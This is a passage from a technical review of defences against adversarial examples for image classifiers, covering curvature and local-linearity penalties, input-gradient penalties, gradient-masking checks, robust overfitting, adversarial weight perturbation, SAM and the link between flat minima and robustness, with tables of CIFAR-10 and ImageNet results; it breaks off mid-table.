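Curvature regularisation (CURE), the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, targets κ instead. Computing a Hessian for 3,072 pixel values would cost far too much, but the gradient at two nearby points reveals the curvature between them. The penalty is

‖∇ₓ L(x + hz) − ∇ₓ L(x)‖²

In one dimension, the two gradients differ by κh. The direction z is the vector of signs of the gradient's components, scaled to length one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose it because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient, so a single direction captures much of the total curvature.

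Each training step computes the gradient at the image, moves the image a distance h along z, and computes the gradient again. It then adds a constant γ times the squared difference between the two gradients to the ordinary loss and updates the weights. The main difference from FGSM training is that the objective doesn't include the loss at the moved image. The outputs of a ReLU network are linear functions of the pixels except at kinks, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The method compares gradients some distance apart to pick up the kinks in between.

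Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in this way for 20 epochs. Under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, a wide ResNet's accuracy rose from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Straightening the loss therefore gave these networks most of the robustness that PGD training does.

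Croce and Hein later tested the wide ResNet with AutoAttack and measured 38.5% accuracy, only 2.9 points below the earlier figure. Mądry and colleagues' own network dropped by a similar 3.0 points, to 44.0%. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) retrained CURE with a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule. It reached 45.4% under their strongest attack, but PGD training with the same changes reached 48.8%.

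CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack. But the weight update requires differentiating through those two passes, which reduces the speed advantage.

### Local linearity regularisation

CURE looks at one direction and one distance. Local linearity regularisation (LLR), which Qin and colleagues introduced, searches the whole budget for the place where the loss departs furthest from a straight line. At a change δ, the gap between the loss and its linear approximation is

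gap(δ) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓ L(x) |

and γ(ε, x) is the largest gap within the budget. In the example with g = 1 and κ = 4, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.5 at a distance of 0.5. The true rise is 1, so the gap is 0.5. By the triangle inequality, every δ in the budget satisfies

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇ₓ L(x) | + γ(ε, x)

If both terms on the right are small, no attack can raise the loss much. LLR therefore minimises

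L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ* · ∇ₓ L(x) |

where δ* is the change with the largest gap, and λ and μ are constants. Each training step begins with a random change to the image, moves it a few times in the direction that widens the gap, and then updates the weights on the full objective. LLR thus keeps an inner search, but looks for the greatest departure from linearity and not for the highest loss.

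Smoothing the loss with LLR allows a much shorter search during training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps gave 0.0% accuracy under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, while four steps gave 45.9% and sixteen gave 46.1%. With too few steps, the network learned a jagged loss that stopped the short attack but not a longer one. LLR penalises that jaggedness, and with two steps and only the γ term it reached 44.5% accuracy. With one step it reached just 1.6%.

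In the main result, on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 and a budget of 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. The attack used to measure robustness ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, on 1,000 test images. LLR trained in 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training, which is the basis for the claimed fivefold speed-up. Without the slope term, LLR's robust accuracy fell to 41.3%, so straightening the loss wasn't enough there. At a budget of 16/255, both methods had robust accuracy below 7%, and LLR lost much more clean accuracy than adversarial training did.

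On CIFAR-10 the search needed 10 or 15 steps, so the large saving did not carry over. Robust accuracy still reached 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for PGD training and 50.5% for TRADES with the same network. Of the 49 models Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack, this was the only one that did not score below its published figure (52.84%, against 52.81% in the paper). But in the same evaluation, a different network scored 53.4%. Rice and colleagues had trained it with PGD and stopped early to avoid robust overfitting.

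### Gradient penalties on ImageNet in 2024

Interest in the plain gradient penalty revived with Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on clean ImageNet photographs with the loss

0.8 · L(f(x), y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓ L(f(x), y)‖₁

Here σ only corrects for the scaling of the pixel values, and ε is 4/255. Apart from the two weights, this is the adversarial loss the network would have if its loss were exactly linear within the budget.

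| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, in 63% of the computing time. This saving is much smaller than LLR's because the baseline takes much less computation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count eight passes through the network for each batch of three-step adversarial training. By that count, training with a 30-step attack, as in LLR's baseline, would need 62. Shortening the attack to three steps therefore saves more than LLR did, and three steps were enough to train a robust model on this network.

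The results of the gradient penalty depended heavily on the activation function, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-50 in the same way, one with ReLU units and two with the smooth alternatives GeLU and SiLU. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network reached 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, the GeLU network 30.0% and the SiLU network 30.6%. With adversarial training, all three scored between 31.6% and 33.4%. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, which leaves gradient descent with little information about how to reduce that gradient. This probably explains some of the poor results of earlier studies. Even in smooth networks, training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate.

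The remaining gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training is consistent with the quadratic formula. At clean images, the gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average gradient length and almost the same curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then moved step by step from each clean image towards an adversarial example. Just outside the clean image, curvature rose sharply in the gradient-penalised network, and its gradient and loss also grew faster than in the adversarially trained one. The penalty controls the slope only at r = 0. Accordingly, its disadvantage in the table grows with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255.

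Another penalty ignores the size of the gradient and rewards the network when the gradients of its class scores are concentrated on the edges of objects in the image, as they are in robust networks. This penalty alone gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a small gradient norm isn't the only way to achieve robustness.

### Could a flat gradient just be hiding the adversarial examples?

PGD follows the input gradient, and all these methods change that gradient, so they could cause gradient masking instead of making the model robust. Early defences based on small gradients often failed this way, so high accuracy under PGD is weak evidence that any of these methods works.

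If an attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than a gradient attack on the same network, the gradients must be misleading. Croce and Hein measured a clear case on CIFAR-10, a 2019 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The table gives accuracy under a gradient attack with the cross-entropy loss, Square Attack (a random search), and the full AutoAttack.

| Network | Gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
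|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CURE, wide ResNet | 41.7% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| LLR | 55.7% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |

For CURE and LLR, the gradient attack beats random search, as it does for PGD training. It does far worse on the last network because of rounding. Dividing that network's outputs by a constant makes the gradient attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

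Another check is to raise the perturbation budget until any classifier should fail. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this with defences that compress an image before classifying it. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a large budget, all of them except Hyperprior failed. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise barely changed the result, which suggests that the gradient was useless to the attack.

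Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran many such checks on their gradient-penalised transformer. Its accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, and doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. The transformer kept 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on examples made against it directly. If its gradients were masked, the transferred examples would tend to be the more effective ones. Together, these results make masking an unlikely explanation for most of the robustness, though they can't prove that no adversarial examples remain. Each network has to be checked separately, because the same method can mask gradients under some settings and not others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence of this for TRADES.

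### Robust overfitting and the input landscape

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, also used the loss landscape around each input to explain why robust accuracy falls late in training. They split the adversarial loss into the clean loss and the extra loss that the attack adds. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the extra loss on test images increasingly exceeded that on training images. The same happened in ordinary training, which suggested that fitting the clean images caused the growing gap.

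To test this, they subtracted a fraction α of the clean loss from the objective of a single-step method. Increasing α shrank the gap between adversarial loss on training and test images. Adding an input-gradient penalty to ordinary training had a similar effect. These experiments support the explanation, but a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a better network. At α = 1, for example, a network that ignores its input would bring this objective to zero and have no gap.

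Li and Spratling also measured each attack's effectiveness as the extra loss it causes, divided by the extra loss that 50-step PGD causes. During training, the loss around the images became more curved, and both FGSM and PGD-10 became less effective. When the researchers weakened the adversarial examples for one epoch, curvature rose. When they raised the curvature by adding noise to the weights, the attacks became weaker. So the process can reinforce itself, as higher curvature weakens the attack and the weaker attack does less to limit curvature.

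Their remedy, AdvLC, penalises the difference between the network's class scores for a clean image and for its adversarial example. It counts only the largest tenth of these differences in each batch. Training already computes both sets of scores, so the penalty adds almost no computation. They compared it with earlier penalties on an 18-layer PreAct ResNet, adding each to an existing form of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

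| Training | Best | End | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 41.8% | 34.2% | 0.047 |
| Single-step + gradient penalty | 44.0% | 36.0% | 0.130 |
| Single-step + CURE | 44.2% | 39.3% | 0.162 |
| Single-step + AdvLC | 47.1% | 42.7% | 0.054 |
| PGD-10 | 46.5% | 40.4% | 0.326 |
| PGD-10 + gradient penalty | 46.5% | 41.9% | 0.425 |
| PGD-10 + CURE | 46.2% | 42.4% | 0.445 |
| PGD-10 + AdvLC | 48.7% | 45.1% | 0.337 |

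Single-step training with AdvLC slightly outperformed plain PGD-10 in a sixth of the time. This is the best evidence here that smoothing can replace a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10. CURE and the gradient penalty improved single-step training, but not to the peak PGD-10 reached. Gradient alignment, a penalty designed for single-step training, raised neither figure in either setting. The "best" figures are slightly inflated because Li and Spratling used the test set to pick the checkpoints.

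Smoothness alone doesn't determine how the methods rank in robustness. At the end of PGD-10 training, CURE had lower input curvature than AdvLC (0.020 against 0.033), but AdvLC was almost three points more robust. Every smoothing penalty tested also reduced clean accuracy somewhat. The paper could not explain why minimising the clean loss makes gradients grow on test images but shrink on training images.

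On the same architecture, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reported 39.6% for their gradient penalty and 42.1% for three-step adversarial training after 300 epochs. Both are well below the 46.5% that PGD-10 reached at its best checkpoint.

### Newer penalties

Recent work has mostly looked for ways to smooth the loss that take less computation or are more selective. Teymourian and colleagues describe ELLE, a 2024 penalty by Rocamora and colleagues that measures how straight the loss is by comparing its values at three random points on a line, so it needs no input gradients. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) limits the steepest slope of any single class score. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two harder sets of small photographs. Robust accuracy was measured with FGSM and PGD, attacks that can fail when a model's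 gradients are masked.

*DeepDefense* (2025) trains the network so that the input gradient points along the image, and applies the same rule at each layer. A small change at right angles to the image then has no first-order effect on the loss, and a change along the image only scales all its pixel values. Like any penalty on the slope at one point, this does not limit how sharply the loss curves farther from that point.

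*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026) finds the directions to which a network responds most strongly, without computing input gradients, and trains the network to be less sensitive along them. For inputs with 784 values, removing seven of these directions from an adversarial change eliminated about two thirds of its effect, while removing seven random directions did almost nothing. Adversarial examples from other models were much less effective than direct attacks, so gradient masking is unlikely. It is unknown whether so few directions matter in larger images.

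Other recent work connects the loss landscape over the inputs with the one over the weights. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) measures input curvature by how fast successive derivatives grow. Penalising this quantity gave about the same accuracy and calibration as sharpness-aware minimisation, which flattens the loss over the weights, but the comparison did not cover resistance to attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) chooses optimiser settings that reduce curvature over the weights, to reduce it over the inputs with less computation than an explicit penalty. This is meant to stabilise the maps that show which parts of an input influenced a prediction. The theory of how flatness over the weights leads to flatness over the inputs is still incomplete.

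## How does training against weight perturbations improve robustness?

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs a network's weights as well as its inputs. At each training step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the adversarial examples, then updates the network using the gradient at the shifted weights. In the original tests, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by between half a percentage point and three points and increased training time by about 8%. Most of the benefit comes from preventing robust overfitting. The theoretical explanation for the benefit is much weaker than the experimental evidence.

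### One training step

Wu, Xia and Wang introduced the method in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. Write R(θ) for the adversarial loss at weights θ. To this they add the amount by which a shift v of the weights raises it:

R(θ) + [R(θ + v) − R(θ)] = R(θ + v)

The bracket is a measure of sharpness, and the sum is simply the adversarial loss at the shifted weights. Written out in full, AWP solves

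min over θ of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ + v), yᵢ) ]

where the shift vₗ of each layer l has to satisfy ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖. Every image has its own change δᵢ, but all the images share one v. The shift is therefore a worst case for the network as a whole, or in practice for one batch.

A training step begins with an ordinary PGD-10 attack on the unshifted network. The program then computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights and takes one step of the permitted size along it, which gives v. Next it computes the gradient again at θ + v, using the same adversarial examples. The update is

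θ ← (θ + v) − η · ∇R(θ + v) − v

The last term undoes the shift, so the network moves from its original weights but in a direction measured at the shifted ones.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, (3, 4), and so has length 5. If γ is 0.01, the shift can be at most 0.05 long. If the gradient at (3, 4) is (0.6, −0.8), the shift is (0.03, −0.04), which moves the layer to (3.03, 3.96). If the gradient at the shifted weights is (0.8, −0.5) and the learning rate is 0.1, AWP applies that gradient to the original weights and updates them from (3, 4) to (2.92, 4.05). Plain SGD would use the gradient at (3, 4) and update them to (2.94, 4.08).

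The limit is relative because the size of a layer's weights is partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The example layer would become (30, 40). A fixed limit of 0.05 would then allow a change of only 0.1% in this layer, but a relative change ten times larger than before in the next. The relative limit grows to 0.5 in this layer and shrinks by a factor of 10 in the next, so the attacker can reach the same set of networks as before. Typical weight sizes also differ between layers, so no single fixed limit would suit them all.

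PGD-10 training already computes about eleven gradients per step, and AWP adds only one more, so it takes little extra time. Wu and colleagues also tried using five and ten steps to find v and got almost the same results. Repeating the cycle of attacking the inputs and then the weights brought small improvements but took much more computation.

### How SAM differs

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed a similar method for ordinary training on clean images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes

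v = ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ + v)

where ρ is the length of the shift, with 0.05 as a good default. The exact gradient of this objective would have another term, because v itself depends on θ. Foret and colleagues left the term out to save time, and in a first experiment including it made the results worse.

Apart from the inputs, SAM differs from AWP mainly in its limit on the weight shift, which is a fixed length for all the weights together. If the two-weight layer above were a whole network, SAM with ρ = 0.05 would produce the same shift as AWP. After the rescaling to (30, 40), SAM's shift would still be 0.05 long, while AWP's would be 0.5. *ASAM* (2021) proposes an adaptive version of SAM that removes this dependence on scale. SAM also doubles the computation of ordinary training because it needs two gradients instead of one, whereas the same extra gradient adds relatively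 little computation to adversarial training.

### Plotting the weight loss landscape

The plots that led Wu and colleagues to AWP show R(θ + αd), the adversarial loss along a random direction d, for a range of positive and negative α. Before plotting, they rescaled each filter's block of weights in d to the same length as the matching block in the network. Without this rescaling, a network with large weights would look flat merely because the shift was small in comparison. AWP's relative limit serves the same purpose. Ten random directions gave curves of similar shape.

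Every point on these curves uses fresh adversarial examples, because reused ones underestimate the loss as the weights move away from α = 0, making the landscape look flatter than it is. Two earlier studies that reused their examples did not find the expected link between the weight loss landscape and robust generalisation. The Hessian measurements by Liu and colleagues and by Feng and Paudice have the same limitation, so their sharpness figures aren't directly comparable with these curves.

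With fresh attacks, a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 showed a flat landscape and a small robust generalisation gap until epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust test accuracy peaked. The landscape then became steadily sharper while the gap widened. The same happened with two other architectures, two other datasets, an ℓ2 budget and two other learning-rate schedules. Wu and colleagues also compared finished networks and found that TRADES, early stopping and two other variants of adversarial training all gave flatter landscapes than the plain method, and that flatter landscapes had smaller gaps.

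Flatness did not predict which network was the most robust, however. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images. The early-stopped network had only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, compared with 84% after the full 200 epochs, so even with no gap its test accuracy would have been only about 60%. A large γ has a similar effect. With γ = 0.02, AWP produced the flattest landscape of the values tested, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. The best results came from values between 0.001 and 0.005, which flatten the landscape while still letting the network fit its training data.

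### The gains

Wu and colleagues added AWP to several methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. MART is related to TRADES but puts more weight on images the network classifies with low confidence. RST (robust self-training) adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary network labels first. Another variant starts from a pre-trained network. Each cell gives the accuracy of wide ResNets without and with AWP.

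| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.1% → 85.6% | 56.1% → 58.1% | 52.6% → 54.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% → 85.4% | 56.3% → 59.3% | 53.1% → 56.2% |
| MART | 84.2% → 84.4% | 58.6% → 60.7% | 51.1% → 54.2% |
| Pre-training | 87.9% → 88.3% | 57.4% → 61.4% | 54.9% → 57.4% |
| RST | 89.7% → 88.3% | 62.6% → 63.7% | 59.5% → 60.1% |

The gains hold under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. They are smallest for RST, perhaps because its extra training images already reduce overfitting. Each robustness figure is the highest that any checkpoint reached on the test images, so both figures in each comparison are slightly inflated.

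Comparing networks at their best checkpoints also hides most of AWP's benefit. On a PreAct ResNet-18, plain adversarial training peaked at 52.8% accuracy under PGD-20 and ended at 44.4%. With AWP, accuracy peaked at 55.4% and ended at 54.7%, an advantage of 2.6 points at the peak and 10.3 at the end of training. AWP's clean accuracy at the peak was lower, at 82.0% compared with 85.6% for plain adversarial training. Weight decay and two kinds of data augmentation also reduced the late decline, but none of them clearly beat early stopping.

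### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues justify AWP with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network with random noise in its weights. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight, and let P be a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before training. For this argument R counts errors under attack instead of adding up cross-entropy. With probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of n training images,

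E[test error at θ + u] ≤ R(θ) + { E[R(θ + u)] − R(θ) } + 4 · √( (KL + ln(2n/τ)) / n )

KL is the divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and the prior. (The paper first puts 1/n in front of the KL term alone, then in front of both terms in the next line, as here.) If σ is a fixed multiple α of ‖θ‖, the last term becomes a constant. The other terms are the training error and the expression in curly brackets, which is the average sharpness around θ. The average rise in R can't exceed the largest rise within the region the noise is drawn from, and AWP lowers that maximum.

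The argument has several gaps. The bound applies to the noisy network, but people use the network without noise. Extending the bound to that network requires assuming that noise in the weights doesn't reduce the test loss. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) states this assumption in a proof and traces it to the SAM paper, whose informal theorem refers only to "some technical conditions". Another gap is that training minimises cross-entropy, not the number of errors.

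Another difficulty is that the prior must be fixed in advance, but here its spread depends on the size of the trained weights. *S2O* (2026) derives a similar bound for noise that is correlated between weights, and it handles the unknown weight scale by covering the possible values with a grid.

The last term is also too large for the bound to limit the error rate. For a Gaussian prior with the same spread as the noise, KL equals 1/(2α²). A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise of standard deviation σ on each has a total length of about 3,300σ. If that length is 1% of ‖θ‖, as in AWP with γ = 0.01, KL is about 55 billion. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the last term is then about 4,200, while an error rate can't exceed 1. (The paper prints 1/(2α) for the KL term, but even then the last term is about 7.) At best, the argument suggests which quantity is worth reducing.

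The bound also doesn't explain why the worst direction should matter. Its sharpness term is an average, so random noise would seem the more natural choice for training.

### Minimising a bound directly

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, called AWP only loosely connected to its bound, and looked for one that they could minimise. The square root makes the usual form hard to handle, so they used a version in which KL enters linearly, divided by a constant β. With Gaussian distributions and a prior of variance σ₀², the best achievable bound is approximately the minimum over θ of

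R(θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2βσ₀²) + (σ₀²/2) · Tr(∇²R(θ))

plus a constant. The second term is ordinary weight decay. The third contains the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It equals the average rise in a quadratic loss when every weight receives random noise of variance σ₀², so the method penalises average sharpness without drawing any noise.

Computing the trace for a whole network takes too long. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise only the top layer, where the trace for one adversarial example has a simple formula:

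‖z‖² · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Here z is the input to the top layer and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The sum is 0.18 for two classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 if both probabilities are 0.5, so the penalty favours small features and confident predictions. In a three-layer network on a toy dataset, penalising only the top layer eventually reduced the trace of the whole network almost as much as penalising every layer.

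On ImageNet, this raised the robust accuracy of vision transformers to 48.9%, 2.7 points above the best competing method. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it matched or beat the alternatives. It also used less memory and computation. But the method applies the penalty to only one layer and drops the higher-order terms, so training no longer minimises a true bound, and the method is less direct than its title implies.

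### Random or worst-case shifts?

Wu and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights during adversarial training works less well than AWP, which suggests that average sharpness isn't all that matters. Random shifts of up to 30% of the weights' length barely changed the landscape or the robustness. A random shift had to be as long as the weights themselves to make the landscape as flat as AWP did with γ = 0.005, a shift 200 times shorter. Noise that large made the network so hard to train that its robustness fell even on the training images.

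The number of weights explains the difference in scale. With 11 million weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/3,300. To a first approximation, a random shift therefore changes the loss by about 1/3,300 as much as a shift of the same length along the gradient.

Small random noise can still help if the training loss makes better use of it. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, extended the TRADES penalty on differences between clean and adversarial outputs to networks with noisy weights. Averaging over many noise samples would take too long, so they approximated each output by a Taylor series in the noise. This adds two terms to the TRADES penalty. One compares how strongly the clean and adversarial outputs respond to a small change in the weights,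 and the other compares how those responses curve.

On a wide ResNet, the noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.0% to 54.2% for TRADES, and from 56.2% to 57.4% for TRADES with AWP. Clean accuracy also rose by about a point in both cases. On its own, the noise gains less than half as much over TRADES as AWP does, and it takes 42% more time per epoch than TRADES and twice the memory. When Jin and colleagues changed the strength of the added terms on a smaller network, AutoAttack accuracy varied between 48.4% and 50.3% without a steady trend. Part of each 1.2-point gain could therefore come from picking a good setting.

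Two studies from 2026 compare random and worst-case weight shifts, though neither uses adversarial examples. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation. SAM reached 80.5% validation accuracy and SGD 76.7%. Replacing SAM's direction with a random one of the same length gave 76.5%, so a shift of that length did not help without the right direction. Random noise with a separately tuned size reached 80.1%, but accuracy on the training images fell to 95.7%, compared with almost 100% for SAM. An ordinary classifier can tolerate that drop, but an adversarially trained one often already has trouble fitting its training data, which may explain why large random shifts did so badly in the AWP experiments.

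In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) measured how well a network tolerates noise in its own weights, which matters for analog chips because they can't store weights exactly. They didn't attack the inputs, so their results don't measure adversarial robustness. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images for the best setting of each method. Noise is relative to the largest weight in each filter.

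| Noise in the weights | SGD | Random shifts | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

SAM did better than random shifts against small noise but worse against large noise. Jacobson and colleagues attributed this weakness to training that stalls before the loss is low, because a large worst-case shift quickly drives the network into a flat region where the gradient is tiny. Increasing the shift gradually from zero improved both methods, and at the highest noise level it raised SAM from 53.6% to 60.2%. AWP with a large γ could fail for the same reason, but none of these studies tested that under attack.

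### Which examples should determine the shift?

AWP shifts the weights to raise the batch's average loss. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) asked which examples need this shift. They first varied its size from one eighth to eight times the usual limit. Small shifts improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones reduced it sharply. They concluded that tolerating weight shifts and resisting attacks compete for the network's capacity, and that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

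They then computed the shift from only some of the adversarial examples. Using those with a low loss eliminated robust overfitting, while using those with a high loss did not prevent it and made the network less robust. This fits the idea that robust overfitting comes from memorising examples the network already handles well. Their method therefore raises the loss only for examples whose loss is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is a cross-entropy of 1.7, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 18%. Few examples fall below the threshold early in training, so the method hardly shifts the weights then.

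On a wide ResNet, the method reached 62.9% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 58.6% for AWP. Under AutoAttack, it reached 54.6%, compared with 54.0% for AWP. The gain was also below one point against an attack with a different loss function, which suggests that most of the improvement was specific to attacks that use cross-entropy.

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, take nearly the opposite view of which examples need attention. They define an image's vulnerability as the rise in loss that an attack causes. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, vulnerability became increasingly uneven across images. At the most robust checkpoint, an attack within the budget still succeeded on about 20% of the training images. About half withstood a change of twice the budget, and for 14% no change of any size along the attack's direction altered the prediction.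 Training had reduced the total loss partly by doing worse on some images to do better on others.

Their method, ISEAT, finds the weight shift v as AWP does. It then minimises the average over the batch of

L(x + δ; θ + v) + λ · w · ‖s(x + δ; θ + v) − s(x; θ)‖²

where s stands for the network's class scores. The second term compares the adversarial example in the shifted network with the clean image in the original one, so it limits the combined effect of both attacks. When TRADES uses AWP, by contrast, both images go through the shifted network, and a change that affects them equally goes unpunished. The factor w depends on the image's rank. In a batch of 128 it is 1 for the most vulnerable image, 127/128 for the next, and 1/128 for the least vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, Li and Spratling switch the penalty on only after the first cut in the learning rate, because applying it earlier reduced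 both clean and robust accuracy.

The following results all come from the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

| Method | Reported by | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Wu and colleagues | 86.1% | 52.6% |
| Plain adversarial training | Li and Spratling | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| AWP | Wu and colleagues | 85.6% | 54.0% |
| AWP on low-loss examples | Li and Spratling | 86.9% | 54.6% |
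| TRADES + AWP | Wu and colleagues | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| ISEAT | Li and Spratling | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| TRADES + AWP + random noise | Jin and colleagues | 86.1% | 57.4% |

The ISEAT paper compares ISEAT with AWP plus plain adversarial training, and ISEAT leads by 2.5 points. Its lead over TRADES with AWP is only 0.4 points, which means little because results for plain adversarial training differ by 0.8 points between two of the papers. The three highest figures come from methods that combine a weight shift with a penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial outputs. That combination seems to matter more than how a method chooses its examples, although MART has a similar penalty and reached only 54.2% with AWP.

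## Do flat minima make a network robust?

Adversarially trained networks at flatter minima tend to be more robust, and training against weight shifts, as AWP does, improves robustness. But the evidence that flatness itself protects a network is weak. The correlation between flatness and robustness varies with the networks compared and the measure of robustness. Training for flatness without adversarial examples improves robustness mainly against very small attacks. In theory, the loss can be flat around an input because the network is confident there, even if its answer is wrong.

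### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the network

Comparing the sharpness of networks requires a measure that doesn't depend on arbitrary details of the weights, but curvature depends on how the weights are scaled. For example, a model with two layers of one weight each multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and both have zero loss. However, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second.

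*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) shows the same effect in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian was 1,990. Scaling the weights up reduced this to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither changed the network's robustness. Both changes are by a factor of about four, which is what doubling or halving the weights would produce, because curvature is a second derivative.

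The remedy is to measure how much the loss rises when each layer's weights shift by a fixed fraction ξ of their own length. In the two-weight model, increasing both weights by 10% multiplies ab by 1.21 and raises the loss to 0.022, whichever minimum the model starts from. AWP also limits the shift in each layer's weights to a fixed fraction of their length.

Stutz and colleagues define two measures on this basis. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in the adversarial loss over random weight shifts, and worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any permitted shift can cause:

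average-case: E[R(θ + v)] − R(θ)

worst-case: max over v of R(θ + v) − R(θ)

Here R is the adversarial loss on test images, and both measures use adversarial examples recomputed at the shifted weights. The average is over ten random shifts with ξ = 0.5, half the length of each layer's weight vector. The worst case is found by using PGD to search over the weights and the images together, with ξ = 0.00075. The random shifts are much longer because short ones barely change the loss, as in the AWP experiments.

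### How closely do flatness and robustness go together?

Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with about twenty variants of adversarial training, many at several settings. Average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. The correlation was only 0.54 for worst-case sharpness, even though this is the kind AWP is designed to reduce. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness across networks.

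The table shows some of the networks. Accuracy is measured under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, at the end of training and with early stopping. Sharpness is measured at the end of training, and lower values mean flatter minima.

| Training | Accuracy, end | Accuracy, early stopping | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
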